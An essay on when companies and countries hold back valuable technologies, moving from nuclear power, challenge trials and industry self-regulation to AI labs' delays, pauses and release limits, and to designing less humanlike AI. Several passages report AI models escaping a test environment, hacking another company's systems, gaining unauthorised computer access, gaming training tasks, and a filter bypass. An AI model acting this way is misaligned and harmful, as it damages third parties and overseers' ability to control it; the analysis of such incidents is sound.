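Countries have made very different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy had shut all its reactors by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Germany closed its last ones in April 2023. The United States never banned reactors, but those begun there in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts blames the increase on ever stricter safety rules. Apart from two units in Georgia, the country has completed no reactor begun after 1978.

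Heninger's estimate for the United States is easy to reproduce. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from reactors instead of coal, at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, Americans would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. But the saving depends on the United States being able to build reactors as cheaply as South Korea, at a quarter of the present American cost. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths.

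The German figures are firmer because they come from a study of what happened. Closing half of the country's reactors raised operating costs by about $1.6 billion a year and climate damage by $1.8 billion, and air pollution caused 1,100 more deaths a year. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

Germany therefore bore real losses for more than a decade. But the government ordered the closures, so the power companies were not acting voluntarily. Germany also had other ways to make electricity, as Barnett and colleagues would point out.

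#### Deliberate infection

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then expose them to the disease. Such a trial can take two months, while in an ordinary trial researchers have to wait for enough people to catch the disease naturally. By one count, 38,000 people volunteered for Covid-19 challenge trials. Researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

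AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made Covid-19 vaccines available two months earlier. It first spread the pandemic's economic cost and deaths evenly over 25 months, which implied that the earlier vaccines would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives in the United States alone. Comparing death rates before and after vaccination gave a lower estimate of 20,000 lives saved.

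The two-month estimate is doubtful. It assumes that researchers could have been ready to start by July 2020, but preparation takes at least eight months, according to the same study. If they had begun preparing in January, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, they would have been ready in September and finished in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* also quotes specialists who doubted that the benefits justified infecting anyone, or that challenge trials were necessary when ordinary trials could recruit 30,000 people or more.

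The study is more convincing on why the trials came so late. Ethics boards must approve medical experiments, and they get the blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives early, so they had little to gain from approving the trials.

#### Who was tempted?

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* drew several lessons from the three studies, mainly that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that defied regulators by infecting volunteers might have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business. Norms also differ between countries, which is why reactors are acceptable in France but not in Italy.

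Another lesson was that restricting the use of a technology can slow its development. Engineers usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them. When the United States stopped ordering reactors, its engineers lost that practice, so reactors stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. This kind of restraint can last because it makes the technology less tempting to use.

The biggest uncertainty was who could have captured the value. The public would have gained most from earlier vaccines. Pfizer might not have gained much, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly, although Heninger thought an extra two months of sales could have been worth billions. He estimated that a large country that cooled the planet would gain only about $10 billion a year, a hundredth of the lowest estimate for the whole world. AI Impacts could not tell "whether the temptation was closer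 to $10B or $1T".

This doubt matters because the sceptic's claim is about companies that would profit from a technology. If most of the benefit goes to others, a company that holds back isn't giving up much. AI Impacts itself expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of reactors or geoengineering.

### Kelly's prohibitions

Kevin Kelly, who argued in *What Technology Wants* that inventions arrive in a largely fixed order, was more pessimistic about restraint. For "The Futility of Prohibition", on his blog The Technium, he looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years. He found about 40, counting only official bans on a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture.

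Few of the bans lasted long. Kelly's longest examples were China's ban on ocean-going ships (three centuries), Italy's ban on silk reeling (two centuries) and Japan's ban on guns (one century). He plotted each ban's length against its starting date and found that recent bans were much shorter. He concluded that prohibitions are "in effect postponements", because a technology banned in one place thrives in another and later returns.

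The chart includes only bans that have ended, which is a serious flaw. On such a chart drawn in 2006, a ban that began in 1500 could appear after lasting up to 506 years, but a ban that began in 1980 could appear only if it had ended within 26. Recent bans would look shorter even if governments had become no worse at keeping them. The chart also leaves out long-lived bans still in force, such as those on biological weapons and atmospheric nuclear tests.

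Kelly also observed that bans do not last much longer than a technology normally takes to become obsolete. He meant this as evidence that bans are futile, but a ban that lasts until nobody wants the technology has worked. His Japanese example is wrong for the same reason as Maas's, though the two disagree about how long the supposed ban lasted.

Most of these bans were attempts to control other people, like the failed prohibitions that Barnett and colleagues cited, so they provide little evidence about voluntary restraint. Kelly's point about location is stronger. A national ban cannot remove a technology from the world if other countries want it, and Germany's reactor closures did not stop China from building more.

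### Why no list gives a success rate

A list of successes is not enough to calculate the odds of restraint, because nobody knows the total number of cases to divide by. That total should include every technology that was feasible, tempting and worrying enough for someone to consider holding back, whether or not anyone did.

Suppose a historian checks Maas's 160 candidates and finds that 40 are genuine cases of restraint. If people went ahead with 60 other tempting technologies, restraint succeeded in 40 cases out of 100. If they went ahead with 1,960, it succeeded in 40 out of 2,000. Now suppose Maas is right about missing records, and another 160 cases of restraint left no trace.

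| | People went ahead with 60 | People went ahead with 1,960 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cases of restraint | 40% | 2% |
| 200 cases of restraint | 77% | 9% |

The same list is consistent with all four rates. More research on the 40 cases would not show which rate is right, because the uncertainty is about technologies not on the list.

This is a form of selection bias, in which the way people find cases affects what the cases seem to show. AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing for cases of resisted temptation, while Kelly looked for bans. Neither method would find a company that briefly considered a safer design and rejected it. The number of cases also depends on what counts as one technology, since the motorcycle speed limit could be a single case or one for every model it slowed.

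A better method would be to start with a list of technologies that experts considered feasible and dangerous, written before anyone knew which would go ahead, and find out what happened to each. That would give a real rate of restraint, though only for dangers experts had noticed.

### Chemical plants inside and outside a pledge

Studies of industry self-regulation avoid much of this problem, because researchers can count the companies that did not join. The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after events such as the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, including continually reducing pollution, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress.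 In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no companies for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

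Members may simply have been different kinds of companies from non-members, so King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Without a comparison with companies outside the programme, members could have cited that fall as proof that the programme worked.

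Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies choose to join. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. So if pollution in Louisiana changes when pressure elsewhere leads Dow to join, the programme is probably the cause.

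The study found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. One explanation is that membership reassured regulators and neighbours, so companies made less effort.

The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana. The exact figure is also uncertain. The draft, which used fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee and an increase of 7–9% in only some of its calculations. The published version put that increase at 15.1%. None of these studies found that the programme reduced pollution.

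Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that joining prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The contrast with pollution makes sense because an explosion damages the owner's plant and draws publicity, so members had their own reasons to prevent accidents and may have needed only advice.

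King and Lenox suspected that the programme lacked independent inspection and real penalties. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which let economists test the idea. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant average effect on accidents either. Perhaps certification did little because the original codes had never specified how far pollution should fall, so an inspector could confirm that a company had a plan to reduce waste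 even if it reduced little.

### Reactor owners who could punish each other

American nuclear utilities set up a much stricter system, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry. Safety practices before the accident had been appalling, and Rees considered the improvement a surprising success for self-regulation.

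The title describes the utilities' situation. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, and American law also required them to share the cost of a large one. INPO sent experienced operators to inspect every plant. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney notes that membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO could also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's nuclear safety agency. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

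INPO had other advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful utility was unlikely to lose customers to a careless one. Safety was also profitable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from 1998 which found that INPO's work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Taking part therefore probably didn't reduce the utilities' profits much, although they did give up independence and privacy.

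The evidence for INPO's effect is weaker than the evidence about Responsible Care. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to separate INPO's influence from the NRC's.

It is not yet clear whether the system can survive among new companies that lack a shared history. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Most of the newcomers have never run a reactor, so they have not seen INPO's methods save them money. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, which may persuade the newcomers to join.

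## What AI companies have held back

Each AI company decides for itself when to hold a model back, and most of the evidence about those decisions comes from the company itself. The industry has no equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions that year and the full one in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two graduate students had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 was finished and working, but OpenAI had nothing to sell, so it gave up little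 by waiting nine months except the goodwill of other researchers, many of whom called the decision a publicity stunt.

Google's engineers had built a chatbot called Meena by January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, the next year, but executives would not release either to the public. Two of the leading engineers left and founded their own chatbot company. Google worried that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. Holding back also protected its business, because Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot might have replaced those results.

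Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. It used Claude for safety research but did not release it, to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within four months the public could use both Claude and Google's Bard. Anthropic said it released Claude because the gap between Claude and what people could already use had narrowed. A firm in the repeated release game behaves the same way, holding back until it sees a rival release.

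The year's delay may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, since ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever made. But nobody knew that in 2022, and ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so the temptation Anthropic resisted was smaller than it looks now.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. In April OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter. OpenAI was therefore roughly meeting the letter's request, though it had not agreed to it. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company that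 July.

### Promises with an exit

Some companies promised restraint in writing and later loosened their promises. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". That October it dropped out of the bidding for a military cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

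Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after more than six and a half years. Two of its executives wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead in AI.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It reasoned that safeguards on one model protect the public much less once an equally dangerous model without them is available.

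That is often true, but the clause also changes what a rival can expect. In the repeated game, a firm deters defectors by being ready to follow them. But a company that has already released a risky model would hardly mind if OpenAI then loosened its own rules, except perhaps for the extra competition. So the clause limits OpenAI's disadvantage when a rival releases a risky model, but does little to deter the rival from releasing it.

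Anthropic retreated further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, which the company said could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, that "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). According to PC Gamer, Anthropic now promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks.

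Anthropic repeated the argument in June, saying that a pause by one laboratory would do little except change who leads the field. It said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Quartz (2026) quotes the company's warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

All three companies cited competition when they loosened their promises, as Karpf and other sceptics would expect. But their written promises were a poor guide to what they did next. Anthropic paused some training twice within ten months of giving up its promise to pause training.

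### A model for partners only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a closed group of partners instead. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company thought AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

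This was withholding rather than delay, and for most customers it did not last long. By 28 May, Anthropic was planning to release models of similar ability to all its customers within weeks, citing "swift progress" on safeguards (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026)). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests. Anthropic still withheld Mythos 5, which ran without the filters on hacking, from everyone except selected partners.

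The filters were a performance cap, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users found them too broad. To investigate attempts to get round them, it also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

#### The withdrawal that Anthropic did not choose

Three days after the release, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company could not quickly separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched the models off for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

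In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected strongly to the directive. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a way past Fable's filters, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any trick, that no known safeguard is perfect, and that applying the directive's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

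In both episodes, a model was kept from the public because hackers might misuse it, but only the first counts as voluntary restraint. In April, Anthropic decided which risk it would not accept, which partners could have the model anyway, and when the safeguards were good enough. In June, officials made all of these decisions and gave the company no time to prepare.

Because of the order, every leading American developer knew from June onwards that the government could take a model off the market in an evening. Kawasaki slowed its motorcycle when a ban seemed possible, and an AI company that delays a risky model may be doing so for a similar reason. When OpenAI delayed a model in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

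### Pauses after the break-ins

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. Both companies stopped some of their training as a result.

OpenAI's second reason was that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, as it announced on 7 August. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and the company said it would. Here a written promise did constrain a company, even though OpenAI had weakened another part of the same document a year earlier.

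OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

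OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after it had announced the slowdown. By then it had concluded that the model reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). Selected security specialists got it first, and most customers were due to get it within days, in a version that would refuse advanced hacking tasks. The staggered release annoyed users, and Altman apologised for it (TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). It also had a practical benefit for OpenAI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was very large and that a limited launch gave the company time to add computing capacity. At the end of September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, again because of security concerns (AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*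 (2026)).

Anthropic took longer to say that it had slowed down. In mid-August it was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By then most of the training had resumed.

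The same statement revealed an earlier pause, four months after it happened. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on thousands of tasks, each scored automatically, and a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was adding tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks and scoring for about a month, found problems with more than 10% of the tasks, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

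These delays held up profitable work, but they are weak evidence that the companies would make sacrifices for outsiders. Unreliable training makes for worse products, and a company whose models break into other firms' computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons of their own to stop and fix the problem, like the stone-saw firm that has to pay for its neighbours' illness.

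Competition seems to have both encouraged and limited the pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought that the two companies, both preparing to go public, were competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. DuPont's executives felt similar pressure in 1988, when they feared that a rival would renounce CFCs first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but ad hoc, and that pacing needed to be predictable and verifiable.

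#### A rule that a model should sometimes fail

Anthropic judged that its models in the break-ins had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Redwood Research, a safety group that examined OpenAI's incident, similarly thought that OpenAI's models had been trying to get a high score. In September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that addresses this behavior. Under the draft, a model that cannot complete a task within the rules would have to fail it, and human control would take priority over capability.

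That would be a performance cap, since the model could have finished the task by a workaround. The cap may lose Microsoft little business, because few companies want an assistant that breaks into a supplier's computer to complete an order, just as few people buy a copier to counterfeit money. But an agent that gives up more often than its rivals will also disappoint some customers on harmless jobs. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide its work from 2027, so the draft has not lost the company any business so far.

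### Anthropic's three measures of November 2026

Anthropic took its next steps without an accident to prompt them. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, mostly proposes laws but also describes what the company had done on its own. Three of the company's measures are easy to confuse, and some news reports treated the first two as one.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The company wanted to use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to make the model do what people intend more reliably. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was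 not good enough.

Separately, Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches, and Amodei gave no end date. Anthropic also temporarily limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further.

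The third measure is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The company called this an experiment. Amodei wants governments to impose a longer version on everyone.

In the terms used for earlier cases, the pretraining delay postpones one product, the release pause withholds products that already exist, and the waiting period is pacing. They also differ in how well they can withstand competition. Anthropic can end the release pause as soon as its filters improve, and a rival's success would give it a strong incentive to conclude that they have improved. The pretraining delay will end within weeks unless the company extends it. Only the waiting period, which has no natural end, requires Anthropic to keep choosing restraint with each new model.

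#### What the delay cost

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced a six-week delay to its main product (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, or that a more careful company was less likely to suffer an expensive disaster. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking at Anthropic had also circulated over the weekend, so one morning's share price can't show whether shareholders punish a company for a delay.

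Anthropic's staff moves are better evidence of a sacrifice. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work with no return date. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and assigning them to security takes them away from the next product. The company was also under pressure from people it had once considered allies. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of safety advocates had just declared that it was not a safe laboratory.

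### Six weeks or three days

Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got a very different number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's computer model of AI progress to estimate how much the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was 2 to 3 days, which the group thought was slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period produced a longer delay, provided that Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model with a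 later endpoint, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
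| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The 42-day training delay matters less than the 14-day delay, mainly because it did not stop research. Anthropic's staff could keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already had. When training starts in January, they can apply everything they learned in the meantime. The next model will arrive late but may be better than it would have been in November, and the models after that may hardly be late at all.

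The waiting period slows research each time a new model arrives. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 1.2 times as fast as they could with the old one. During a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model makes them twice as fast, they lose 7 days. Over ten models that each doubled the speed of research, they would lose 70 days.

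This simple arithmetic also shows that waiting can never set researchers back more than 14 days per model, because they still have the previous one. Gould and Bostock similarly explained the modest effect they found by noting that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Waiting matters most when models are improving quickly, which may be happening now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

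These forecasts model events that have never happened, and they assume more restraint than Anthropic has promised. Lifland said that for the longer waits Amodei proposed as law, he had generously assumed the rule would cover every small improvement. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company will decide which models qualify. The wait also would not slow a rival that doesn't adopt it.

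Even so, Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can be a large commercial risk for a company and still give the public very little extra time. Amodei compared six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which shows the size of that risk. Lifland measured how much extra time the world would have before AI becomes dangerous.

The delay can still be worthwhile despite the small number. Its stated purpose was to improve security before there was a new model to steal. If Anthropic does that by January, the next model will spend less time poorly guarded, even if later and more dangerous models arrive almost on schedule.

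### Would it have happened anyway?

Readers can't tell from Amodei's essay when Anthropic would otherwise have started training. StanislavKrym (2026) copied the key passage to the online forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, where one reader asked whether the company had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would now refine them as part of its normal cycle. Another reader replied that using the announcement as cover for racing ahead would be so outrageous that an employee would probably expose it.

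A leak is plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if it only gave a flattering description of a delay it already expected. Large training runs often start late because chips, data or code are not ready. It would help to see a schedule from before the decision, showing a November start and the computing power set aside for it, and to know how the chips were used instead. If Anthropic used them during the six weeks to run experiments for the same model, it rearranged its work more than it slowed down.

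Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". They could probably find out whether researchers used a new model during its 14-day wait, because computer systems normally record who uses what. They would find it much harder to determine what the company would have done if it had cared less about safety.

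The commercial cost of restraint is as hard to confirm as the motive for it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gave no figure in the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes the company, gave a more mixed account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic sometimes accepts some short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

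Companies also choose which delays to announce, and when. Anthropic had an obvious reason to describe its April freeze in August, when people were asking whether it took safety seriously. The public record doesn't show how often AI companies, or the fission physicists before them, considered a pause and decided against it.

### A discovery that two companies kept to themselves

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

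The companies mainly gave up some scientific credit, though not all of it, since they announced that the discovery exists. Security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet until people have had time to fix it, so neither company was likely to lose customers by doing the same. Publishing would have hurt them far more, because they rely on the internet's cryptography as much as anyone. Both have brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

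The research can continue, as it did under Szilard's secrecy in 1940, but the secret may be just as hard to keep. Two competitors found these weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and everyone else now knows from the joint announcement that there is something to look for.

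## Making AI less humanlike

Most proposals for holding AI back concern what models can do, but Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, proposed limiting how human they seem. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected that within a few years almost anyone could build an AI that appears to be conscious, mostly with existing tools. He feared that many people would believe such an AI was conscious and campaign for its rights. He wanted companies to build AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness". It would always present itself as an AI, and would never claim to feel jealous, to suffer or to want a life of its own. Engineers might also build in moments that break the illusion of consciousness. Suleyman hoped the industry would agree on such norms, and thought the law might have to require some of them.

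Suleyman saw no evidence that today's AI is conscious and called research on AI welfare premature and dangerous. People who take that research seriously can object that a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any.

The complaint about humanlike machines is older than chatbots. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, trace it to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who in 1993 criticised programs that talk like people. They contrast a program that displays "This is a multiple choice exercise" with one that begins "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions".

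Critics of such limits usually object that users want warmth and that rivals will supply it. The two engineers who left Google when it held back its early chatbots founded Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Elon Musk's company xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion a month before Suleyman's essay appeared. Those who favour limits reply that some humanlike traits don't make an assistant more useful. For example, claiming to have missed its user doesn't make an assistant better at producing spreadsheets. If most users agree, dropping such claims would cost a company about as little as Volvo's speed limit did.

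Suleyman's own account complicates this reply. He listed a long memory and the ability to set goals and act without asking permission among the things that make an AI seem conscious, and he conceded that both make an AI far more useful. A company could stop its AI from claiming to suffer without removing either feature, but an assistant that remembers a year of conversations may still seem conscious.

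### Which answer people pick

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, who work at Stanford University, built a measure of humanlike tone. They used OpenAI's early model GPT-2 to calculate how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" and how likely it is to follow "It said":

humanlike tone = log [ P(he or she said the text) / P(it said the text) ]

"Hello!" scores above zero, and a line of code scores below zero. The researchers then scored more than 400,000 examples from five collections in which someone had chosen between two answers to the same prompt. On average, the preferred answers were slightly less humanlike in all five. Greetings were an exception, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

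This is weaker evidence about what users prefer than it sounds. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the collections, and in another, people on Reddit voted on comments by other people. The less humanlike answer was also often better in other ways. For example, when asked its age, one model said it was 30, while another said it was an AI without a physical form. Someone who chose the second answer may have done so because it was true.

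Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which the less humanlike answer had won. Its tone became less humanlike and its overall score on a standard benchmark rose. But a comparison model trained on 500 pairs chosen without regard to tone improved about as much, so the change of tone probably didn't cause the improvement. The score fell on the part of the benchmark that tests chat, where the approved answers tend to be friendlier. On one set of maths problems, the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so any model that avoided the word had an advantage.

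In a more direct test, three people compared the less humanlike model's answer with the original's for each of 500 prompts. The majority chose the less humanlike model for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, which is no clear preference. Some liked the original's friendliness, while others said the new answers were more to the point or disliked an AI that pretended to be sorry. Most users would apparently not miss the pleasantries much, but the experiment doesn't show that they want a colder assistant.

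A much larger share wanted the opposite in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a study that Google researchers helped run. After 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, 76.2% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI.

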